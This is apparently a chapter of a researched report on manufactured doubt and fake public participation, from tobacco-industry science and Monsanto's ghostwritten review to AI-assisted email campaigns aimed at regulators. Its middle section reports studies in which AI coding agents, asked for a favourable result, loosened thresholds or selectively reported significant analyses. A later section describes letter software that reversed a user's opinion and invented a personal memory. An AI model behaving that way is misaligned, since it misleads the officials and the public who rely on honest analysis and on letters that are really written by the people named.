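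A firm that wants to change a rule would therefore probably gain more from a few detailed letters by apparently independent people than from a million copies of the same paragraph. In 2017 the contractors could only copy names and shuffle phrases. One template with certain words altered produced 1.3 million comments, which Kao found by clustering (grouping similar texts). Current AI models can give each invented citizen a different argument, in good English and with references to the text of the rule.

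## How does manufactured doubt work, and what could AI add?

Officials who write health or environmental rules rely heavily on scientific studies, so a firm can delay a rule by making strong science look unsettled, without faking letters from the public. The tobacco industry developed this tactic in the 1950s, mostly using real research.

### The tobacco method

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran the article "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours, and national newspapers covered the result. The heads of six major American tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and agreed on a response in December 1953. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts this history, drawing on *Merchants of Doubt*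 (Oreskes and Conway, 2010). According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, the head of Hill and Knowlton, convinced the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it.

In 1954 the tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. Its stated purpose was to support research on smoking and health, but in practice it looked for, funded and publicised research that contradicted the growing evidence against cigarettes. That year it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others. The companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

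The tobacco industry's research committee funded some excellent research. It supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist at the National Cancer Institute who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding helped the industry because it offered another explanation for a smoker's tumour.

The companies also wanted experts who seemed to have no connection with them. Philip Morris later planned regional teams of "independent" experts on secondhand smoke, overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers, according to *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of the company's ties to a research institute in Bangkok.

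Some of these methods predate the tobacco industry's campaign. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the sugar industry set up its own research foundation in 1943. The foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, moved to the tobacco committee in 1954. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* cites Oreskes and Conway for the view that tobacco's methods later became a playbook for several other industries and campaigners.

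The tobacco committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, lasted 44 years. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that a 1998 legal settlement dissolved it along with two other industry research bodies. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found in a federal racketeering case that the tobacco companies had deceived the public about smoking, and she barred them from recreating the form or function of those bodies.

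### How true results can mislead

A firm can mislead people without inventing data. Suppose half of all laboratory rats develop tumours anyway, and a chemical raises the rate to 55%. Twenty laboratories each expose ten rats to it. Studies this small often go wrong by chance. On average, about ten laboratories will find tumours in six or more rats, five will find them in exactly five, and five will find them in four or fewer, which makes the chemical look protective.

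The manufacturer prints the five favourable studies in a pamphlet. Those studies found 17 tumours in 50 rats, while all twenty studies found 110 in 200. An official initially sees a 25% chance that the chemical raises the tumour rate to 55% and a 75% chance that it lowers the rate to 45%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each tumour multiplies the odds of harm by 55/45 and each healthy rat divides them by the same ratio. The official takes the pamphlet at face value and counts its studies as new evidence even after reading them elsewhere.

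| Studies the official reads directly | Belief in harm without the pamphlet | Belief in harm with the pamphlet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1% |
| Ten typical studies | 71% | 9% |
| All twenty | 95% | 43% |

If the same 200 rats had been split into two studies of 100, each study would have had only about a 13% chance of pointing the wrong way, so about three times out of four the manufacturer would have had no misleading result to publish.

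Weatherall and colleagues simulated this process with networks of scientists and policy makers. The scientists shared their results honestly, but a propagandist passed on to the policy makers only the real results that favoured the wrong answer. Under many settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the falsehood. Policy makers did better when they consulted more scientists, when studies were larger and when the true effect was bigger.

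Adding scientists often made things worse if the policy makers kept listening to the same number of them, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to choose from. When the propagandist was replaced by a journalist who always reported one study from each side, policy makers learned the truth more slowly than when the journalist picked two studies at random.

A firm can also run its own studies and publish only the favorable ones, which works best if the studies are tiny. In the extreme case Weatherall and colleagues describe, a firm with enough money for 1,000 observations would run 1,000 studies of one observation each. In the rat example, it could publish about 450 studies in which the exposed rat stayed healthy.

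The simulation shows that selective sharing can work, but it can't show how much the practice delayed tobacco regulation. Smoking was part of everyday life, and the industry also made large political contributions. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge both points but think the historical record and the model together make a strong case.

They conclude that producing biased science, or committing outright fraud, is often "simply not worth it". In terms of the break-even formula, a firm that quotes studies selectively spends little and has almost nothing to lose if somebody notices, because the studies are real and quoting them is usually legal. Inventing data would risk a scandal for little extra benefit. This is a good reason to expect AI fabrication to play a smaller part in scientific disputes than in fake reviews.

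### What ExxonMobil knew

ExxonMobil had accurate forecasts of global warming while its leaders told the public that the science was too uncertain. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects all 16 known projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in seven internal memos and five published papers, and compares them with the temperatures that followed.

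Depending on the scoring method, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matched independent scientists' forecasts. By the simplest method, six of the 16 were inaccurate, and four of those predicted too little warming.

Company scientists also forecast that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that "science is not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

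Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits over the industry's conduct, so they aren't neutral. Also, nobody in 1982 could be sure that the company's forecasts would prove right. But the forecasts agreed with those of outside scientists at the time, and the company's leaders could have told the public so. To create doubt, they only had to demand more certainty than climate science could then provide. They did not need to falsify their scientists' work, some of which appeared in journals.

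### The ghostwritten glyphosate review

Manufacturing doubt can involve fabrication, and the best example is ghostwriting, in which a company writes a paper that outside scientists sign. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review concluding that Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Its named authors were Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. In an internal email that emerged through a lawsuit in 2017, a Monsanto employee suggested keeping down the cost of a new paper by writing it in-house and having outside scientists "edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

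The journal took another eight years to act. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reported that Oreskes and Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, asked for a retraction in July 2025, after finding that the review was among the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient. The editor, Martin van den Berg, said that nobody had raised the matter with him before. In his notice, published that November, he also objected that the authors had relied on unpublished Monsanto studies of cancer when other studies existed. Nestle (2026), who quotes the notice, also lists the concern that Monsanto may have paid the authors without disclosure in the paper.

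Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the paper's acknowledgements properly described the company's involvement because they thanked Monsanto scientists for significant contributions. It added that regulators worldwide had judged glyphosate safe when used as directed. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, said in 2017 that it had found no evidence that he broke its rule against signing ghostwritten papers.

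Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, want the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue that the editor identified no scientific error, that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviewers who saw them reached the same conclusion. Their 66 signatories include current or retired staff of the chemical company Dow and the consultancy Exponent. One signatory, Helmut Greim, led one of the later reviews they cite. Even so, they are right that ghostwriting does not make a conclusion false. Their argument is weaker on authorship, because the email describes who wrote the paper and later rat studies can't settle that question.

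The review's effect on regulators may have been smaller than its citations suggest. According to AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*, the European food safety regulator said in 2017 that it had known about the Monsanto link and that the disputed review papers were two of about 700 references. In a statement published in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, one of the two people who requested the retraction said that Monsanto had also ghostwritten a 2013 successor, which has not been retracted.

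Nobody has shown that Monsanto invented any data for the review. Under the four-part test, the lies were about the speaker and, to a disputed extent, the sponsor. The company wanted the authority of outside toxicologists, as Philip Morris had wanted "independent" experts. So fabrication may be most useful to a firm in a scientific dispute for hiding who is making the argument.

### Could AI write science for a sponsor?

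AI makes it cheaper to write a review like Monsanto's, but the writing was probably never the main obstacle. A company also needs a respected toxicologist willing to sign the review, and AI can't supply one. The company could invent a toxicologist, but an editor could catch this by checking the university's staff list.

Undeclared AI writing is already reaching journals. Glynn (2024, updated November 2025) analysed 768 suspected cases and found that journals corrected extremely few of them after publication. The cases include undeclared AI use of any kind, so they don't show how many of the papers, if any, served a company that paid for them. No confirmed case of a company commissioning an AI-written paper under a false name is widely known.

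AI could make more difference to the analysis. Researchers choose which people to include, what to measure and which factors to control for, and different reasonable choices can give different answers. Twenty independent analyses of pure noise have a 64% chance of producing at least one result that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Analysts working by hand may have time for only a few analyses, but a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs its own programs) can try hundreds.

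*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI analysts testing the same hypothesis on the same data used many defensible methods and reached meaningfully different conclusions. A sponsor could run all these analyses and publish the result it liked, just as the manufacturer in the rat example chose five studies out of twenty. A reviewer would probably not notice the selection. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents given different personas explored different sets of analyses. Many of their final reports passed a review of their methods, because each method was acceptable in itself and the reviewer could not see the discarded analyses.

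AI agents do not always give a biased client the result it wants. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The estimates barely moved, but one agent changed its verdicts, in one run by loosening its threshold to accept a weaker result. The other reported significant results in the expected direction in 5% of cases, down from 15.8%.

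Models also differ in how they respond to such a request. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gave models the data from a well-known 1994 economics paper and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked statistically favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis each time. In another test, on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its own search but still returned to its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. A company might therefore publish a biased result even if its AI seemed careful, and a company that wanted a biased result could try several models until one produced it.

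The same tools can expose the problem. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* recommends that researchers report the full spread of results from many analyses and publish the exact prompts they used. A regulator could require both before accepting an industry study, and AI would let the company comply at little cost.

### An industry-funded critic

The American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, has paid for an AI tool that criticises research on whether chemicals harm people. Cox's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a “Causal Research Assistant”* describes the project, which began in September 2023. The assistant examines how epidemiological papers infer causes from statistical links and suggests improvements. A trial with authors and reviewers at the journal *Global Epidemiology* ended early because too few people took part.

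The council expanded the work in September 2024 so that users could upload groups of papers on a chemical's claimed health effects and receive a critique of each paper and an analysis of the whole group. The aim was to automate this as far as possible, ideally entirely. A further expansion in April 2025 added checks against a standard list of what observational studies should report. Cox planned to test it on five to seven studies, or sets of studies, relevant to regulation.

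The council discloses its funding and the tool invents nothing, so this isn't AI fabrication. Better criticism of weak studies would also be useful, because epidemiologists sometimes claim more than their data can support. But researchers can't ethically expose people to a suspected poison for decades, so almost any study of long-term harm has gaps that a critic can list. A company could run the tool only on studies that find harm, producing a detailed critique of each one while leaving its own studies alone. Each criticism might be fair and the overall impression still false, as in the rat pamphlet. A simple safeguard would be to run the tool on both sides' studies and publish all the results.

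Researchers have also built AI tools that make industry influence easier to see. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* (DeBono, Amar and colleagues, 2025) applies one to studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. Such a tool could save officials from searching thousands of papers for industry ties, but it can only find ties that leave some trace in the text or in public records, so it would probably miss a ghostwriter whom nobody named.

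### Invented experts in the press

Newspapers are easier to deceive than scientific journals. In January 2026 the British trade publication Press Gazette named more than 50 apparently invented experts whom the press had featured over 1,000 times. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) reports that one of them, Barbara Santini, a supposed psychiatrist working for a sex toy site, does not exist. Many of the experts had AI-generated pictures and AI-written comments. Some of the agencies behind such material kept changing email addresses to avoid being blocked. Pressflow, a service that connects journalists with sources, rejected 25 of 37 applicants in one surge because it doubted they were genuine.

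Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, checked 250 articles that quoted experts in five British newspapers. In 24 of them, the expert did not exist, could not be traced or was not named. Press Gazette picked these newspapers because they had published fakes before, so the share of almost 10% is not an estimate for the whole press. The count also mixes anonymous experts with invented ones. In one confirmed case, the company Global Work and Travel admitted that its widely quoted travel writer Jessie Chambers was not a real person, but defended her as a "representative voice" for its staff's combined expertise.

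These companies sold products and mostly wanted links from newspaper websites, which raise their own sites in search results. Press Gazette did not report that any of them tried to cast doubt on science. But an invented psychiatrist who can be quoted in newspapers dozens of times to promote a shop could probably also be quoted questioning a health study. A journalist in a hurry may not check the source, especially if the quote provides the "other side" of a story. In Weatherall and colleagues' simulation, giving both sides equal space slowed people in reaching the right conclusion even when the evidence was lopsided, which suggests why such a quote would help a company.

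An invented expert would be much less useful in a regulator's hearing or a court, where opponents can investigate a witness's career. This gave the tobacco companies good reason to recruit real scientists. Paying a real expert is also often legal, so a firm that can afford to do so has little reason to invent one.

### Calling real evidence a fake

AI can help even a firm that fabricates nothing, because the firm can claim that genuine evidence against it is a deepfake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend in 2018, according to Michigan Public (2023). The man in Jiangsu exploited the same doubt when he called a carmaker's genuine video AI-generated.

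Tesla came close to using this argument in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Model X hit a concrete barrier in California in 2018. Huang's family blamed Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and wanted to use videos of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoting it. Tesla would not confirm that the videos were genuine, and argued that Musk's fame made him a target for deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker found this "deeply troubling" and wrote that it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake" (Nayak and O'Kane, 2023, *Elon Musk’s lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could be deepfakes*).

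The judge ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours by video link. The family's lawyers could ask only whether he was the person in the recordings, not whether his statements were true. Tesla's lawyer then told her that the company had not meant to suggest the videos were deepfakes, and had raised the issue because deepfakes exist. So Tesla never claimed that any particular video was false. It gained some delay and a limit on the questions, but the judge did not let it avoid the evidence.

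The argument should work better outside court. It lowers the chance, in the break-even formula, that anyone ties a lie to the firm, because even a genuine leaked email becomes easier to dismiss. If documents like those that exposed Samsung in Taiwan appeared online today, the company could call them AI-made, and many readers might wait for proof. But a regulator could still follow the payments, as Taiwan's did, and Monsanto could hardly disown emails that came out through a lawsuit. The liar's dividend is therefore most useful against evidence from a leaker who wants to stay anonymous, because confirming that the documents are real may reveal who supplied them.

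## Are firms sending regulators AI-written letters from the public?

Consultants and industry groups have recently sent officials thousands of emails in ordinary people's names, using companies that advertise AI writing tools. Some of the people named have said they never agreed to this. A company's role is clearest in North Carolina, where a pipeline developer acknowledged a campaign of near-identical emails, but nobody has shown that AI wrote them, and the campaign may not have needed AI. A Californian group acknowledged that AI helped to write its letters supporting a film-studio merger, but it won't name its funders, and nobody has shown that a company paid.

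### The gas-heater emails in Southern California

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules to discourage gas heating. The rules would have required manufacturers to raise electric models to 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and to pay fees on gas appliances. Buyers could still have bought gas models. The district expected the rules to remove six tons of smog-forming pollution a day and prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

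Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract a handful of comments. The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, DC, that sells software for contacting officials. Government Technology republished the article as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and did not hide it. In August 2025, two months after the vote, he promoted the campaign in a sponsored interview with Campaigns & Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*.

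Klink said in the interview that he had wanted "real emails from real voters". Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said the company had approached over half a million people from its own database, or about 25 people for every email sent. The campaign had two rounds because the district amended the rules halfway through. Klink said the second round produced three times as many emails as the first, which would be about 5,000 and then 15,000. If many people wrote in both rounds, the campaign had closer to 15,000 supporters than 20,000, even if every email was genuine.

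Klink also said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results. A contractor who promises a certain number of letters has a reason to cut corners when real supporters run short, as the lead generators did in the 2017 net neutrality campaign. The guarantee doesn't show that CiviClick did so.

### What five replies can show

The district's staff noticed oddities in the emails. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one sender thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted. Several emails under different names came from a single CiviClick address. The shared address could have an innocent explanation, since some software sends letters on behalf of its users. The thank-you note looks more like a template sent to the wrong person.

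Staff then asked 172 of the people named as senders whether they had written. Only five replied. Two said they had, and three said they knew nothing about it.

The five replies can't establish what share of the 172 emails was fake, although 60% of them were denials. The unauthorised share could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 people who did not answer had really written, to nearly 99%, if none of them had. Even if the five were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%, and they probably weren't random. Somebody who had never heard of the rules might have deleted the district's question as spam, or might have been angry enough to answer when a genuine sender would not bother. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, all of whom denied writing, but the Sierra Club supported the rules and four people are also too small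 a sample.

The district contacted enough people but got too few replies. If 5% of the emails were unauthorised, 59 replies from randomly chosen senders would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such email. Staff could probably have got that many replies by telephone. The three denials still matter, because each means that either a resident forgot sending an email or somebody forged it.

### Did AI write them?

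The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied to the newspaper and Takemura that the campaign used any, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Wilkins, in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*, reports that the company's advertised features include an automatic message generator that varies its wording at random and supplies unlimited subject lines.

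Clevinger's denial fits awkwardly with his sponsored interview, in which he contrasted CiviClick with platforms that send standard form letters and praised its "personalized 1-to-1 messages" and individual storytelling. But a template with interchangeable phrases can also personalise letters without AI, as in the net neutrality comments. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the air district examined the emails' language and metadata and found them suspect, but did not definitively conclude that AI wrote them. Headlines that call the emails AI-generated therefore go further than the evidence, though whether AI wrote them makes little difference to a resident whose name appeared without permission.

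### Who paid, and did it work?

Klink would not tell the Los Angeles Times who had funded the campaign. Clevinger said that Klink had raised the money, so it probably came from one or more clients or donors. The gas industry is an obvious suspect because Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), which openly opposed the rules. But the firm has more than 100 clients, Klink also runs his own business, and property and business groups opposed the rules too. CiviClick may not have been the only contractor. *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a search tool built by supporters of the rules, lists both CiviClick and Swing Strategies, a Sacramento firm, as bulk submitters.

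The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, so the emails could have decided the result by swaying two members. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Evan George of UCLA's Emmett Institute, an environmental law centre, watched the meeting online and wrote in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* that many members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

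But the board was under a lot of other pressure. SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to lobby against the rules, and by Klink's count almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed them. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. In the weeks before the vote, US attorney Bill Essayli warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people attended the meeting in person or online, and many objected to the cost of converting their homes.

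Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate the emails' effect. Klink called CiviClick's work "the ultimate difference" in what was effectively an advertisement for CiviClick, and supporters of the rules would rather blame fraud than admit they lost the argument. The emails may well have tipped the vote, but there isn't enough evidence to separate their effect from other influences. The board sent the rules back to a committee, and by March 2026 it had set no date for reconsidering them. For companies that sell gas or gas heaters, the delay is valuable even if the rules eventually pass.

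Environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Takemura reported in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* reports that 22 state and local officials joined the request and extended it to a second campaign, in the San Francisco Bay Area. No finding from any such investigation is widely known.

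### Ten denials in the Bay Area

The Bay Area campaign was much smaller, but the evidence of forgery is better. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities and fossil fuel companies, used a public records request to obtain 85 emails sent to board members of the Bay Area Air District. The San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* confirmed that at least ten of them carried the names of people who had not consented. One of the ten, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "I never wrote the letter." The confirmed cases make up about 12% of the emails, and the real share may be higher.

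Sierra Club (2026) identified the organiser as the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66. The coalition sent the emails through Speak4, a platform that, like CiviClick, advertises its use of AI. Nobody has shown that AI wrote these emails, or that any particular member of the council paid for them or knew that some were forged.

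The senders supposedly wanted the district to study the social and economic effects of its rules. The law already requires such studies, according to a Sierra Club press release that CleanTechnica reprinted as *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign*. A resident could easily not know that, but an industry association that deals with the regulator should have known. Demanding more study is also a familiar way to slow a rule down.

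The emails also went privately to board members, so nobody outside the agency could check the names until someone requested the records. By contrast, journalists could investigate the net neutrality comments because the FCC published them. A board member may get only a few dozen emails on such a subject, so 85 could make an opinion look widely held.

Environmental groups also send officials mass messages. On its page *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules*, Earthjustice invites people to write to the same agency. It puts its name on the page, warns users that their messages may become public and tells them they will receive its emails. An official who gets a thousand of these letters can easily find out who organised them.

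### A pipeline company's emails backfire

In July 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, began receiving emails supporting a Williams Companies gas pipeline expansion that would lay 24 miles of new pipe in the area. Soraghan (2025) reported in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* that Commissioner Dan Besse counted between 1,000 and 1,500 messages, nearly all the same. Some arrived at three in the morning, and one came from the address "sexdemon@mocospace.com". When Besse and the board's Republican chairman, Don Martin, wrote back, residents said they had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them.

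Two Williams representatives described the campaign differently. A spokesperson said residents had sent the emails themselves through a web page, where they could check the draft, and that some might have forgotten doing so. Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that the company had asked unnamed "groups" to contact them. He said the senders had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure", but did not confirm that they had all agreed to this particular message. He apologised and said Williams had asked the groups to stop.

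Clevinger, whose company also delivered these emails, said that an intermediary he could not name had used CiviClick on behalf of Williams. "CiviClick does not run campaigns for anyone," he told Soraghan, comparing himself to an airline executive being asked about the in-flight film. Weeks earlier, in the sponsored interview about Southern California, he had said that CiviClick approached half a million people from its own database, and he called the work gruelling. The two campaigns may have used different services, but a company that finds the senders for one campaign can't claim that it only ever delivers messages.

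Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025) concluded that Williams had paid for an AI service to deceive officials. It is fairly clear that Williams paid, but not that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick says that legislative staff are 86% less likely to flag messages from its AI generator as form emails. The Forsyth emails were so alike that the commissioners spotted them at once, so a template explains them better than an AI generator does.

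The campaign failed and may have hurt the company's cause. Besse had doubted that he could find four votes against the project on a board with four Republicans and three Democrats. In late August the commissioners voted unanimously to tell federal officials to deny the permit unless the county's safety and environmental concerns were resolved. Besse told Carolina Political Review that the company had "shot themselves in the foot". He told Soraghan, more cautiously, that the sloppy emails had not caused the result but hadn't helped. The resolution listed other concerns, including electricity bills and the risk of putting a fourth gas pipeline beside three others.

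Williams had little to lose from embarrassment in Forsyth County. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission decides on the permit, a county resolution is only advice, and two other counties had already endorsed the project. The low stakes may be why nobody took more care over the emails.

### Letters for the Paramount merger

The best evidence of AI writing comes from Neighbors for Strong Communities, the group that urged Californians in August 2026 to ask Bonta to drop his lawsuit against the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. The group drafted its letters with software from Influent, a company co-founded by Tanner Kelly. The archival film producer saw a suggestion on the site to describe a time of unemployment or money trouble, then typed 14 words against the merger. The software returned a draft in favour of the merger, with an invented memory that followed the site's suggestion.

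The Contrarian published Kelly's response in a second article. He conceded that the case had "uncovered something that should not have happened" and said the group had strengthened its safeguards against inventing personal details. He also noted, correctly, that the producer knew it was an advocacy campaign and had entered an opposing view to see what would happen. His assurance, as the article quotes it, covers invented details but not reversed opinions. When the producer went back, the survey had closed. The group had not announced a check of the letters it had already drafted or advised earlier participants to reread theirs.

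Kelly told The Intercept in August that hundreds of real people were taking part, and later told the producer that thousands were. The group has still not named its donors. Techdirt's *Paramount Caught Using ‘Astroturf’ Group To Drum Up Fake Support For Merger* presented Paramount's involvement as fact, although Kelly denies it and The Intercept, which it cited, had not established it. The timing and message suited Paramount, but others who wanted the merger for their own reasons could have funded the group.

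The producer also found an earlier campaign by the same group in Knoxville, Tennessee, where officials were considering removing Flock surveillance cameras. Residents received texts from "Knox County Neighbors for Strong Communities" and traced them to an address in Washington, DC, and a Californian phone number. According to one resident, the group's site sent a message straight to the county commission in the name of anyone who answered its questions in favour of the cameras, but did not do this for opponents or undecided people. If this account is right, the Knoxville site gave people less control than the Californian one, where they had to send the draft themselves. Nobody has shown that Flock paid for the Knoxville campaign.

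### When does help with writing become fabrication?

Few letters to officials are entirely the sender's own work. People sign petitions that others wrote, copy paragraphs from campaign websites and get help with their spelling. Three questions help to distinguish such assistance from fabrication.

- **Consent:** did the person named agree to send this message to this official?
- **Authorship:** did the opinion, and any personal facts, come from that person?
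- **Sponsor:** can the official tell who organised and paid for the campaign?

Consent has to cover the particular message. A resident who once ticked a box supporting "reliable energy" has not agreed to write to the county about a pipeline. Blanket consent is more defensible when people know how it will be used. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that lets people register an objection to housing projects and then automatically sends it to every project under review. These objections aren't forged, because the users want them sent, but a planner learns very little from them about any particular project.

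A person can be the author of a letter without choosing its words. A shop worker who opposes a rule but writes English badly is still the author of an objection phrased by a chatbot if they read the argument and agree with it. But agreeing to an invented memory doesn't make it true. If a supporter of the merger had read the memory invented for the producer and sent it anyway, they would share responsibility for the lie with the group.

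Campaigns do not have to be neutral. Earthjustice has no duty to deliver letters from people who like gas boilers, and Neighbors for Strong Communities could properly have turned the producer away. One-sided recruitment means only that officials can't estimate the balance of public opinion from the letters, whereas presenting an opponent as a supporter is fabrication.

The table applies the three questions to the campaigns.

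| Campaign | Consent | Authorship | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California heaters | Three of five people who replied denied it | Text supplied through CiviClick, AI use denied | Consultant known, payer not |
| Bay Area air rules | At least 10 of 85 people had not consented | Not the work of those ten | Industry association identified, its funders not |
| Forsyth County pipeline | Several residents denied it, and the company relied on a general opt-in | Near-identical text | Williams, which admitted it when challenged |
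| Merger letters | Users had to send the draft themselves | In one known case AI invented a memory and reversed an opinion | Undisclosed |
| Knoxville cameras | One resident says the site sent letters itself | Text written by the site | Undisclosed |
| Earthjustice appeal | Visitors choose to send a message | Campaign's position, which senders adopt | Named on the page |

The hardest case is one in which everybody consents. Suppose 5,000 people click a button to oppose a rule, and AI writes each of them a different letter, one about the power grid, another about a grandmother's heating bill. The opposition and the number of people are real, but the official will assume that all 5,000 thought carefully about the rule, when each spent two seconds on it. A form letter does not mislead in this way, because anyone who sees a second copy knows it came from a campaign.

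Varying the letters is honest when the differences reflect what each person actually said, but deceptive when a campaign does it to hide that the letters share an organiser. CiviClick comes close to advertising the deceptive use when it claims that legislative staff are less likely to flag its messages as form emails. The grandmother's heating bill is a separate problem, since it is false if there is no grandmother. A campaign could avoid most of these problems by adding a line to each letter such as "written with AI using a tool from the Common Sense Coalition". The line would cost nothing, but it would make the letters seem less independent, and the client is paying for that appearance of independence.

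### Could officials catch it?

*AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (Goddard, 2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that automation and AI often help generate the large volumes of comments on energy projects and green regulations. The passage it quotes gives no figures. A reliable count would be difficult, because the known cases were noticed through the senders' carelessness, not through anything distinctive about AI writing. The Forsyth commissioners noticed identical emails sent at odd hours, and staff in Southern California noticed a sudden flood of emails, several of which came from one address under different names. Fifty different, well-argued letters sent to a board over two months would show none of these signs. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, people could barely tell AI-written product reviews from real ones, and there is no obvious reason why officials would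 do better with letters.

Officials can check who sent a comment more easily than whether AI wrote it. The Southern California district is considering a secure portal for comments and a requirement that a human verify every submission. An automatic reply asking each sender to confirm would probably have exposed the Bay Area forgeries, provided the email addresses belonged to the people named. But counting only confirmed comments could discard many honest ones. When the Southern California district contacted 172 people, only two confirmed their emails. At that rate, the district would have counted about 230 of all 20,000 comments. A request sent within seconds of a comment should get many more answers than one sent months later, but some genuine senders would still ignore it.

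Planners interviewed by Planning Magazine suggested lighter checks, such as asking for a postcode. This is easier for people who have little time or worry about privacy, but it would do little to stop the campaigns described here. The merger draft already included the producer's postcode, and many of the Forsyth emails gave valid names, addresses and locations. A postcode check stops a bot that invents people, but not a contractor using real people's details from a marketing database.

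Confirming identities also settles only the question of consent. The producer would have passed any identity check, since the name and email address were genuine, and so would the 5,000 people who each clicked a button. No check on the sender can show who paid, because most senders don't know. The software's buyer does know, so an agency that receives thousands of letters through one platform could ask the platform for its client's name before counting them. Klink and Clevinger, who declined to answer that question eight months after the vote, would have had to answer it beforehand.

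## Who does the faking, and can it be traced to the client?

A company that wants a fake campaign usually doesn't make it, and may never meet the people who do. It might instruct a law firm or a public affairs firm, which hires a subcontractor, which uses software to write the posts and run the accounts. The firm may never ask how the subcontractor works, and the subcontractor may never learn who the client is. To prove that the company ordered the fakery, an outsider has to connect all three.

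Each extra firm between the client and the fake accounts makes the client harder to trace. The large firm in the break-even example expects to gain $600,000 from a smear that costs $20,000, and would lose $200 million if somebody exposed it. Suppose an investigator has a one in five chance of success at each step (the odds are invented). The first step is to trace the accounts to whoever runs them, and each later step is to find out who hired the business just identified.

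| Firms between the client and the accounts | Steps to trace | Chance of reaching the client | Expected penalty | Average result, before the firms' fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | $40 million | −$39.4 million |
| Subcontractor | 2 | 4% | $8 million | −$7.4 million |
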